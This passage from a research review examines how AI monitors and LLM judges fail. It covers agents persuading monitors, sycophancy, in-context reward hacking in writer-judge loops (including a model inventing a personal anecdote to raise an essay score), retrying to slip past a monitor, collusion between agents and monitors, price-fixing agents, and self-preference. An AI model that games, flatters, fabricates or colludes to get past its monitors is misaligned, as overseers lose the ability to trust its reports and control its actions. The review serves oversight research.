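The reading results are harder to interpret. Models' answers moved toward the politics of the texts they had read. Grok 4 still changed its answers 83% to 90% of the time after Geng and colleagues blacked out the sentences in conservative texts most closely related to the questions. These rates are high because the test used a few texts and topics chosen for it. The researchers take the result to mean that the broader context matters more than specific information. If they are right, a monitor could absorb an attitude from a long transcript that never argues for it. But a book contains many sentences that bear on a question indirectly, and the blackout may have missed them, since the method, as the researchers acknowledge, mainly detects similar wording.

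None of these models had to judge a case by applying rules. Suttle and Lillis (2026) came closer to testing this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 legal disputes on which appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, or Ireland had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for each side. The AI judges were 20 model configurations, including three of the four advocates and some models tested at more than one level of reasoning. Each judge read one argument per side, always from different advocates. The advocates appeared at random on either side, so each would win half the time if a judge ignored the quality of the arguments.

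Every judge favored some advocates. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time on average, and the strongest beat the weakest in 63% to 91% of cases. The judges were probably responding in part to better legal arguments. Advocates that had seen the arguments from the real case beat the same advocates without them in all eight comparisons, though usually by small margins. But two law graduates who rated the arguments didn't rate GPT-4o's as poorly as the judges did. The graduates also agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so it is hard to say which arguments the judges should have preferred.

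In a further test, each judge first decided the case without arguments and then read one argument for the other side, either in a fresh prompt or as a reply to its earlier decision, which it could still see. The table shows how often the decision changed.

| Judge | Fresh prompt | Reply to its own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
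| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 29% | 88% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 93% | 69% |

Gemini's 7% is no more than ordinary inconsistency, because Gemini departed from its usual answer in 8% of trials with no arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer almost as rarely when the argument came in a fresh prompt, but did so more than half the time when it came as a reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which training for helpfulness can produce. The small Gemma model that Kumaran and colleagues tested did the opposite and kept its earlier answers when it could see them.

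An agent that argues against a refusal is in the position of that user. For some monitors, then, the format of the exchange may matter more than the content of the agent's messages. The judge's tendency to agree largely disappeared when it was given both sides, since there was no single party to agree with, but a monitor usually receives only the agent's side.

### Judges that hardly move

Other judges fail to change their verdicts even when they should. The safety judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* mostly kept their verdicts when given new context, and they responded even less to changes in the definition of safety. The researchers wrote two altered definitions. One classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe, and the other classed even neutral information on a sensitive subject as unsafe. On texts in four languages, the 13 judges changed about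 5% of their verdicts, although following the new definitions would have meant changing more than 15%. Removing the definition altogether made almost no difference to their accuracy.

The judges could understand new rules, and most correctly applied an absurd one under which only ball sports were unsafe. When the researchers kept the altered definitions but asked for "category 1" or "category 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. The Bayesian explanation in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* is that training gives judges such strong priors about what is safe that an instruction barely shifts them.

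This seems to contradict Weng and colleagues, whose judges did respond to a more lenient policy. But that policy changed how much proof a violation required, and the judges were reading records of agents' actions. Judges have probably had far less training on assessing such records than on deciding whether a request about self-harm is acceptable. If so, monitors of agents may be easier to sway than the safety judges in this study.

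Verdicts can also stay the same because a judge hasn't noticed a change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested whether judges can tell when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They made small edits to claims and had three people check whether each edit made the claim stronger than the evidence allowed. Some edits widened a claim's scope, such as from one population to all populations, and others made it more forceful, such as by deleting "may". Control edits changed only things like formatting and word order.

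Seven judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the control edits, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56% of those edits, and the worst caught 9%. The judges noticed 38% of the edits that widened a claim's scope, 26% of those that made a claim more forceful, and 21% of those that deleted a hedge.

A coding agent can overstate its findings in the same ways. "The tests I ran passed" might become "all tests pass", or "this probably fixes the bug" might become "this fixes the bug". A monitor that overlooks such changes would look very stable in a test that only reworded its cases. If a changed verdict counts as a detection, the two averages correspond to a d′ of roughly 1.1, about half that of the example monitor. Most of these judges are small, cheap models, but such models are also attractive as monitors.

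The legal experiment has an even clearer case of misleading stability. With both sides present, GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting was among the least persuadable judges, but it changed its decision 82% of the time after reading a single argument in a fresh prompt. Reversing the order of the parties flipped its decision in 58% of cases, so it had apparently resisted the better advocate only because it couldn't tell which advocate was better.

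### Why a judge can be both pliable and rigid

Whether an explanation changes a monitor's verdict depends partly on how suspicious the monitor already was. Suppose a monitor blocks any action with a suspicion of 50% or more, and an agent offers an explanation that the monitor treats as ten times more likely to come from an innocent agent than a guilty one. If the monitor's suspicion was 99%, the odds of guilt fall from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, or 91%, and it still blocks the action. If its suspicion was 60%, it falls to 13%, and the monitor allows the action. The monitor gives the explanation the same weight in both cases, but counting changed verdicts would make it look rigid in the first and pliable in the second.

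The cases used in these studies fit this pattern. Suttle and Lillis picked disputes that had divided appeal judges, and Geng and colleagues picked risky requests that one model answered and another refused. The safety judges mostly assessed familiar kinds of harmful and harmless text. A monitor's judgments of clear cases may therefore be fairly hard to shift, and persuasion should mostly affect its judgments of borderline actions. In Temkit's experiment, the earlier verdicts likewise had the most effect where the models' judgments already wavered.

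Strong priors can't explain every case, since a judge that misses a deleted "may" probably has no strong opinion about the sentence. It is underweighting a relevant detail, and it might also be swayed by something irrelevant, such as praise. A test that shows a judge ignoring useful information therefore doesn't show that it will ignore flattery. An operator could keep flattery from the judge by withholding the agent's prose, but this would also withhold the useful information in it.

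A strong prior also protects a monitor only if the monitor doesn't count the same argument twice. In the 99% example, a second explanation of equal weight would lower the monitor's suspicion to just under 50%, and a third would lower it to 9%. These updates would be correct if each explanation contained independent evidence, but if the agent is repeating itself, only the first should count.

Geng and colleagues measured shifts after two to ten rounds of persuasion. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed most of their stated answers in the early rounds and then leveled off, which suggests that they didn't keep counting repetition as new evidence. But their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. The researchers tested the models immediately afterwards, so it isn't known whether either change would have faded as the models turned to other work.

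## Rising scores when a writer and its judge work in a loop

In most of the persuasion experiments, someone tried to change a judge's mind. But premise 5, that something selects for output that makes the judge more lenient, can hold without anyone trying. Suppose a model drafts a report and revises it using a judge's scores and suggestions, and the score rises after a few rounds. The report may be better, but it may also contain more of whatever this judge overrates, or the judge may have become more lenient during the exchange.

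### Selection without training

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better. Developers usually encounter it in training, which changes a model's weights. In-context reward hacking needs no training, because the model has the judge's comments in its context window and uses them to revise each draft.

Choosing between drafts is enough to make scores rise. Suppose a model writes four drafts and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Each score is the draft's true quality plus the judge's error, which vary independently, each with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the winning draft scores about 1.5 points above a typical draft, but only half of that difference is quality. If all four drafts are equally good, the winner still scores about 1 point above average, all of it error. Grading the draft again will probably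 remove a random error, but not one that comes from a fixed preference, such as for certain words.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a working system in which an automated optimizer rewrote the instructions of a model that identified defects and explained its findings. The judge of those explanations gave extra weight to certain keywords, and the optimizer arrived at instructions that made the model wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of them. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that the judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the precision of the defect reports stayed the same.

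Only errors that favor some drafts over others can be exploited like this. As Wahi points out, a judge that gives every draft the same undeserved bonus still ranks the drafts correctly, so choosing the highest score does no harm.

In the same way, an agent that retries after a refusal can end up selecting the attempts its monitor misses. Claude Code's monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The true figure is probably much lower, since a monitor that blocks one version of a command will usually block a similar one.

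The scores rise here because the work changes. The judge would still give the same draft the same verdict, so its standard hasn't changed and this isn't steering yet. An experiment on steering has to separate changes in the judge from changes in the work.

### Five rounds of essay revision

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested a loop between a writer and its judge on 23 college application essays written by people. A model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested improvements. The same model, acting as writer, then revised the essay. After five rounds there were six versions of each essay, including the original. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

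The judge in the loop could see earlier drafts and its own earlier feedback. For comparison, an identical judge scored each essay without seeing this history and had no influence on the revisions. The researchers also hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds. Three of them graded each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human scores and leveled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Scores from the judge without history stayed close to the human scores. The humans and the judge in the loop both reported continued improvement only on grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the human scores stopped rising after the first revision or fell in the later rounds.

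In one of the published GPT-3.5 examples, the judge asked for deeper reflection on how the student's experience had shaped their leadership. The writer added a sentence at the end saying that the experience had shaped their leadership, and the judge raised the essay's score for depth from 7 to 9. In the next round, the writer returned what appears to be the same essay, but the judge lowered its score for depth from 9 to 8 and for detail from 9 to 7. Some of the movement in any single essay's scores was therefore noise.

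In a GPT-4 example, the judge asked for personal anecdotes. The writer invented a memory of feeling lonely at college, in an essay meant for a college application, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The judge could not check whether the story was true. An agent whose monitor asks for evidence of the user's approval could likewise claim falsely that the user had approved.

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the GPT-3.5 writer and judge could see.

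| Writer sees | Judge sees | Gap between judge and human scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 earlier round | 1 earlier round | Clear |
| 3 earlier rounds | 3 earlier rounds | Clear, and larger |
| 1 earlier round | 3 earlier rounds | Not statistically significant |
| 3 earlier rounds | 1 earlier round | Not statistically significant |

Whether the two histories matched therefore seemed to matter more than their length. When they matched, a longer history widened the gap.

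GPT-4's scores were also higher than the human scores, but by less, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to this. But *COBALT* (2026), which tested whether models would defend a correct program when the feedback came from faulty tests, found considerable in-context reward hacking even in the latest models of the time.

### Whether the judge or the essays changed

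The three sets of scores make it possible to divide the rise in the loop judge's score into three parts:

rise = effect of history + exploited errors + real improvement

The effect of history is how much the gap grows between the scores from the judge with history and the judge without it. Both judges read the same essay, so a difference between their scores can't come from the essay. The effect of exploited errors is how much the gap grows between the scores from the judge without history and the human scores, since that judge starts fresh each time and only the essays have changed. Real improvement is the change in the human scores.

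Suppose both judges and the humans give an essay a 6 at first. After five rounds, the judge with history gives it an 8, the judge without history a 7, and the humans a 6.5. Of the 2-point rise, 1 point comes from the history, half a point from the writer exploiting the judge's errors, and half a point from real improvement.

When GPT-3.5 scored the essays without the history, it scored them much as the humans did, so most of the excess over the human scores came from the history rather than from changes in the essays that fooled the model. This is some of the most direct evidence that a judge can become more lenient during a long exchange. Similarly, the live exam evaluator gave higher grades turn by turn than the same model gave to the finished transcripts.

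But the history contained earlier drafts, earlier scores and the judge's own advice, and the experiment doesn't show which of these raised the scores. It could be the advice, because a judge that has asked for more reflection may give a writer credit for adding some, even if the addition is empty. In that case, any writer that follows the advice would make the judge more lenient, and steering wouldn't need the selection that premise 5 describes. The history's effect may also depend on its content. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, most judges were stricter when told that a text was a revision with a low earlier score.

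It is also unclear whether the judge overrated only the essay it had helped revise or lowered its standard for everything, because nobody showed it an unrelated essay partway through the exchange. A monitor with the narrower problem might give in to an agent that keeps revising one request, while a monitor with the broader problem might also allow an unrelated dangerous command later.

The results for unequal histories are harder to explain. Simple carryover should also have raised the scores from a judge that saw three earlier rounds, even when the writer saw only one. Pan and colleagues propose that a shared history leads the writer and the judge to misread the rubric in the same way. They also suggest that the two share weaknesses because they are the same model, but this fits less well because the judge without history was the same model too. With only 23 essays in each setting, unequal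 histories may have inflated the scores by too little to detect.

### Revision with a fresh judge

Several newer studies give every draft to a judge that hasn't seen the earlier ones. These studies can detect real improvement or exploited errors, but not the effect of history that Pan and colleagues found.

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) has the best controls. Seven models each wrote projects that downloaded a dataset, analyzed it and reported the results in a short paper. Software ran the code, and a grader model scored the project against a 26-item rubric. Twice, the writer received the scores, the comments and a record of what had run, and revised its work. Each model worked with every grader, including itself, which made 49 pairs and 147 runs. The grading prompt contained no earlier marks.

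The average score rose from 59% to 76%. To find out how much of this came from feedback, Alexander also had the writers revise twice without any feedback, and ran other sessions in which they had all the time and tool calls at once. The six models that hadn't written a project then graded it, with these average results:

| Writer | First version | Revised without feedback | Revised with feedback | One long session |
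|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93% | 93% | 94% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 90% | 92% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77% | 78% | 87% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63% | 81% | 86% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 70% | 71% | 50% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 14% | 31% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% | 8% | 45% | 0% |
| All writers | 58% | 65% | 73% | 63% |

Revising without any feedback accounted for almost half of the 15-point gain. Scores from the grader in the loop rose 17 points, only slightly more than the 15-point rise in scores from other models, which hadn't written the project. If the writers had mainly exploited one grader's preferences, the other graders' scores should have risen much less.

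Some of the improvement was clearly real. Haiku 4.5 got zero on 15 of its 21 first versions because it had made up its data and presented them as genuine. It rarely fixed this problem without feedback, but its scores rose sharply once a grader pointed it out. Seven of its final versions still contained data values typed into the code.

It is less clear whether the analyses became more accurate. No human reviewed the projects, and the writers had the rubric, so they could aim at its items. Alexander also planted faults in a project that had scored 95%. Replacing real data with random numbers cut the average score to 14%, but a wrong headline result lowered it only to 92%, so a revision could easily have introduced such a mistake and still raised the score. The share of projects that ran without errors, which doesn't depend on a grader's opinion, ended at 79% with feedback and 80% without it.

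Small gains may also be noise. When a grader scored the same final version three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average. About half of the changes in the third round were smaller than the grader's variation.

*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) also compared revision with and without a judge's feedback, using patent applications. Over four rounds, the judge's average score for a model with little reasoning rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10 with feedback and to 6.33 without it. The feedback therefore accounted for less than a third of the 1.28-point gain.

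A patent attorney separately scored 22 of the drafts. The judge's scores averaged 1.85 points higher than the attorney's, but they followed the attorney's closely for the quality of the figures (a correlation of 0.83). The correlation was only 0.10 for the strength of the patent claims and 0.04 for how well an application would survive examination. Higher scores from the judge are therefore reasonable evidence of better figures, but little evidence that an attorney would find the claims stronger.

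Feedback can also make work worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) used a program to check the results of repair loops, so the outcome didn't depend on a judge's opinion. When the judge giving the feedback hadn't seen the evidence it needed, the outputs got worse in each of three rounds.

### Criticisms that disappear without a fix

In peer review, a paper's score can rise because reviewers stop mentioning its faults. In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference in which models reviewed papers by humans and by other models. A model then revised the low-scoring papers in response to the reviews, and their scores rose by 0.26 to 0.43 points out of 10, depending on the reviewer and on whether a human or a model had written the paper. Some of that rise would probably have happened without revision, because papers chosen for their low scores have often been unlucky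 in their reviewers and tend to score higher the next time.

The researchers then compared 22 papers with their revisions and listed the criticisms that had disappeared from the second set of reviews. They set aside 56 that no rewriting could have fixed, such as requests for new experiments. Human annotators found that the revisions had addressed 81 of the other 174 criticisms but not the remaining 93. If the 56 set aside also remained valid, about two thirds of the criticisms that disappeared had never been resolved.

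So the revisions did improve the papers, but a criticism's disappearance was poor evidence that the revision had fixed the problem. The revised text didn't necessarily fool the reviewers, because two reviews of an unchanged paper will also raise different points. Li and colleagues don't report how many criticisms would have disappeared from a second review of the original.

A separate test points more clearly to inflation. When a model polished 40% of a human-written paper without changing its content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, nearly as much as human-written papers gained from a full revision based on the reviews. Clearer writing may justify some of the increase.

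Scores don't rise in every loop. Some papers about the risks and failures of language models still scored low after six versions, and GPT-5.5's average score for them fell from 5.00 to 4.75. The researchers noticed these papers because their scores had stayed low, so the papers aren't typical. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) found that up to ten rounds of edits based on a model's reviews could raise the scores of 36% of 984 papers.

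### A rise with no outside check

*HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that carries out economic research, from choosing a question to writing the paper. A reviewer model scores each draft and can request more analysis. Across 12 completed runs, the average score rose from 4.8 out of 10 for the first draft to 6.3 for the last. The clarity score rose by 2.1 points, but the novelty score rose by only 0.3.

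Some of this improvement is plausibly real. The reviewer often asked for more statistical checks, and the system ran new analyses in response. It also makes sense that rewriting would improve a paper's clarity more than its originality. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and reviewed the papers, and no human or other model scored them. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that this makes the evaluation potentially circular.

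The way the loop ends could also have raised the final scores. The reviewer decides whether a draft needs more work, so a draft that happens to get a generous review is more likely to be the last. Suppose every draft of a paper deserves a 5, the reviewer gives each one a 4, 5 or 6 with equal probability, and the loop stops at the first 6 or after three drafts. First drafts would average 5.0 and final drafts about 5.6, even though neither the quality of the drafts nor the reviewer's standard had changed.

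## Collusion, shared errors and leniency toward one's own work

In Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, the same model wrote and judged the essays. Developers also often build monitors from their own models, so a monitor may be a copy of the agent it checks or a closely related model. Such a monitor could be too lenient for reasons largely unrelated to scores or arguments in its context.

A monitor might collude with the agent, letting bad actions pass in return for something the agent has done or will do for it. Shared errors can also lead the monitor to approve bad work, without any such arrangement, because it misses the same faults as the agent. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own output, or output like its own, over equally good work from other sources.

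All of these produce the same lenient verdict, but an operator can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time.

| What the operator changes | Collusion | Shared errors | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent treated the monitor in the past | Leniency changes | No change | No change |
| Who produced the work, keeping the fault the same | Leniency may change | No change | Leniency falls |
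| The monitor has to do the task itself | May get it right | Makes the same mistake | May get it right |

Even an honest monitor may be more lenient toward an agent with a clean record, and the calculations on earned trust showed that this can be justified. In the first test, the operator therefore has to vary the agent's favors to the monitor rather than its good behavior, for example by changing whether the agent approved the monitor's own work the week before.

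### A supervisor who sides with the worker

Economists have studied this problem in human organizations. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; journal version 1986) models a principal who hires a supervisor to watch an agent. In the main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the owner can see only that the parts arrive. The supervisor inspects a sample and reports the number of faults.

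If the owner can see every payment, the owner can pay the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves no reason to lie, and pay the worker less when the supervisor reports more faults. But suppose the worker can pay the supervisor secretly. If a bad report would cost the worker 10, the worker can offer the supervisor 5 to hide the faults, which leaves each of them 5 better off. Tying the supervisor's pay to the report doesn't help, because the two can choose whichever report brings them the most money in total and split it. In this example the reports become worthless, so the owner shouldn't hire a supervisor.

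That result holds only if the owner has no other evidence of quality. If customers later return faulty parts, the owner can make the supervisor's pay depend on the returns.

Tirole notes that hidden payments usually aren't money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in French organizations mostly sided with their employees and were a poor source of information about their own shops. Long relationships make such coalitions easier to enforce. Tirole suggests this is one reason firms hire outside consultants and governments move civil servants between posts.

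A monitored model usually has no money to offer its monitor, so it would have to offer favors instead. Two agents that review each other's code can trade approvals. But if a monitor only reads an agent's actions, and the agent never checks the monitor's work, the agent has no obvious favor to offer.

### When mutual leniency can last

A supervisor who hides a worker's faults needs some reason to expect the worker to return the favor later. In a repeated relationship, the threat of losing future favors can provide that reason.

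Suppose two agents check each other's work. In each round, each of them gains v from mutual leniency, compared with a round in which both report honestly. An agent that breaks the arrangement by reporting honestly gains g once, but its partner then reports honestly in every later round. Let d be the chance, from one round to the next, that the relationship continues and both sides remember it. The expected loss from breaking the arrangement is

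dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv/(1 − d)

Mutual leniency can therefore last if

g ≤ dv/(1 − d), which is the same as d ≥ g/(g + v)

With g = 4 and v = 1, d must be at least 0.8. If the agents have a 95% chance of meeting again but the software keeps their history only 80% of the time, d is 0.76, which is too low to sustain the arrangement. Meeting the condition doesn't mean that leniency will develop, since two agents that always report honestly also have no reason to change.

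A language model has no salary, so g and v need another meaning. They could be points it is instructed to maximize, or whatever its training rewarded. Training a monitor to catch violations should raise g. If agents take turns as worker and reviewer, v could be the benefit of getting their own work approved. A fresh context sets d to zero, and leniency then lasts only if honest reporting gains the monitor nothing. A monitor that wanted the agent's plan to succeed could still be lenient, since it would need no bargain.

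All this assumes that models respond to such incentives the way a calculating player would, which is an empirical question.

### Copies that reason alike

Two copies of a model might be able to cooperate without memory. Each could reason that the other will probably reach the same conclusion, so if it chooses to be lenient, the other probably will too. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

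Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, worked out how similar the players would have to be. In their theory, b is the chance that the other player changes course in the same way if you do. Applied to the two reviewers, an agent that switches from leniency to honesty loses v with probability b and gains g with probability 1 − b. Staying lenient is at least as good if

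b ≥ g/(g + v)

This is the same threshold as for d, so similarity can substitute for memory. In the example with g = 4 and v = 1, the copies would need to make the same choice at least 80% of the time.

Kundu and colleagues also tested nine models on a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, all but the oldest model almost always defected. They then told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

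Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score supposedly came from random dice rolls or coin tosses. Models also tended to rate themselves as highly similar to another model after reading its reasoning, even when the two models' answers often differed. A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought might likewise overestimate its similarity to the agent.

Cooperation also requires the copies to settle on the same arrangement. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models games that players win by independently choosing the same option. The models often did as well as people or better. Coordination improved substantially when the models came from the same family. More reasoning didn't help and sometimes made coordination worse.

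None of this transfers directly to a one-way monitor. The two players in these games face the same choice with the same instructions, while a monitor and an agent have different jobs and prompts. And if copies did coordinate without memory, the monitor would be lenient from its first verdict rather than drifting toward leniency. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how cooperation could, in theory, develop gradually. Identical agents begin by defecting, but a run of matching choices can convince both that the other mirrors them, after which they cooperate. This requires the agents to remember those earlier rounds.

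### Collusion in markets

The best-studied form of collusion between language models is price fixing. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which two GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market for 300 rounds. The agents had instructions to maximize long-run profit but none to collude, and they could see a window of recent history. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that prices ended up above the competitive level, and that Fish and colleagues looked for strategies that reward a rival for high prices and punish it for low ones.

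*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tacit collusion even by a small reasoning model, with 7 billion parameters. The agents began with the belief that prices should be near the competitive level, so that the researchers could see whether they would learn to collude.

The results in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) fit the repeated-game condition fairly well. Pairs of patient agents, which value future profits highly, kept prices high, and mixing different kinds of agents weakened the collusion. A difference in model size alone did not weaken it, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's price.

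Selection can make collusion more stable. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automated process rewrote the agents' prompts to increase profit. The resulting prompts contained tactics for coordinating without communication, and these tactics also worked in markets the agents hadn't seen. This is an example of premise 5 because the process selected only for profit.

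Pricing agents have an obvious motive to collude, though, because each earns more when both prices are high. Most monitors don't share in the agent's gains. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) included an overseer model that scored the sellers' messages for signs of collusion in every round. But the experiment tested whether oversight would discourage the sellers from colluding with each other, not whether the overseer would join them.

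### Agents that check each other

No published study appears to show a monitor and its monitored model developing collusion over time. The nearest evidence concerns pairs of agents that check each other. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), two agents each checked a Python function for bugs and then accepted or rejected the other's result. The rule allowed an agent to accept only after reading the other's complete log, but the logs were far too long for the 200-character messages the agents could send, so they could follow the rule only by rejecting. But an agent received 10 points for each verdict that matched whether the other's work was correct, so accepting usually earned more points.

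After some episodes of this, pairs began to accept each other's work based on a short summary. Cahyono saved 15 such histories for each of three models and resumed them under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents then accepted the other's work.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
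| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for accepting, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The repeated-game condition doesn't easily explain the second row. Once the reward stopped, accepting earned nothing, so v was zero and the arrangement should have collapsed. Instead, the agents' record of past acceptances seems to have sustained it. Deleting only part of that record often didn't end the arrangement. Without the old chat messages, GPT-6-Luna stopped completely, but DeepSeek carried on as before.

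Cahyono also replaced one agent of each pair with a fresh copy, which comes close to the first test in the table at the start of this section. When the reward was stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still accepted it in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini had accepted it more often with their old partners (88% and 100%), so their leniency depended partly on the partner. DeepSeek's leniency hardly depended on the partner, so "collusion" is a doubtful name for it. When the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept unverified work too. Within five episodes, the agents were accepting each other's work in 15 of 30 runs that paired a fresh agent with an experienced GPT-6-Luna agent, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two fresh agents.

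In a last test, Cahyono removed the message limit and planted faulty work. The agents now read the full logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty results. Earlier, they had come to treat a summary as sufficient evidence and hadn't been covering for each other's mistakes. In this report's terms, their standard had dropped but their discrimination was intact.

This is probably more relevant to monitoring than a secret bargain. A monitor with a rule it can't follow in practice might also learn to make exceptions, and its memory could preserve them after the reason for them has gone. But the experimenter's reward and the impossible rule started the change here, and both agents were judges as well as workers. Cahyono leaves the capture of an auditor to future work.

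### Faults that both models miss

A monitor that keeps approving one model's bad work may just share that model's blind spots. If an agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong and the monitor independently misses 10% of those errors, bad work gets through on 1% of tasks. If the monitor makes exactly the same mistakes as the agent, bad work gets through on the full 10%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will give the same answer at least 81% of the time, even if their mistakes are unrelated. Their measure, called CAPA, removes this chance agreement:

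CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agreed 90.5% of the time, CAPA would be about 0.5. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

The researchers had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions in two formats. They calculated CAPA from the multiple-choice answers, and nine judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing a solution. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains much of this correlation, since more accurate models are also more similar to a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only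 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama had nevertheless done better on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge model marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself. It therefore overestimates the accuracy of models that are less accurate than it is, especially those from its own provider.

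More capable models may make this worse. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These findings are correlational, so similarity may not be the cause of the higher marks. Adding judges may also help less than it seems. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, while independent judges would almost never have all been wrong on the same item.

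Developers often train one model on text written by another, which can make the two more alike. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favor the resulting "student" if they are related to its teacher, whether the judge is the teacher itself, a model derived from it, or another model from its family. The bias was larger when the judge and teacher were more closely related and when a larger share of the student's training data came from the teacher.

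A developer that trains each new agent on more text written by models in the monitor's family could see its monitor approve more and more. If the monitor is frozen, only the agent's mistakes would have changed, so this wouldn't be drift.

### Leniency toward one's own work

Studies have often reported that LLM judges prefer their own answers, but a good model should prefer its answers when they are better. Even a preference for its own wrong answers might only mean that it can't tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) used a control to separate self-preference from these other explanations. They took questions on which a judge's answer was worse than a rival's and measured how often the judge still voted for its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured how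 often the judge voted for that. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on one set of open-ended questions.

| Judge's size (parameters) | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
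| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest judges performed close to chance. The largest made fewer mistakes, but self-preference caused about half of them. These results come from one family of older models on one dataset, so the trend may not hold elsewhere. Across all the experiments, about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance.

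In the raw ratings that Chae and colleagues collected, three of ten judges rated their own selections of ideas significantly higher than other models' selections, and two rated their own significantly lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. By contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Judges favored other answers from their model family by about as much. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding names would not have fixed it.

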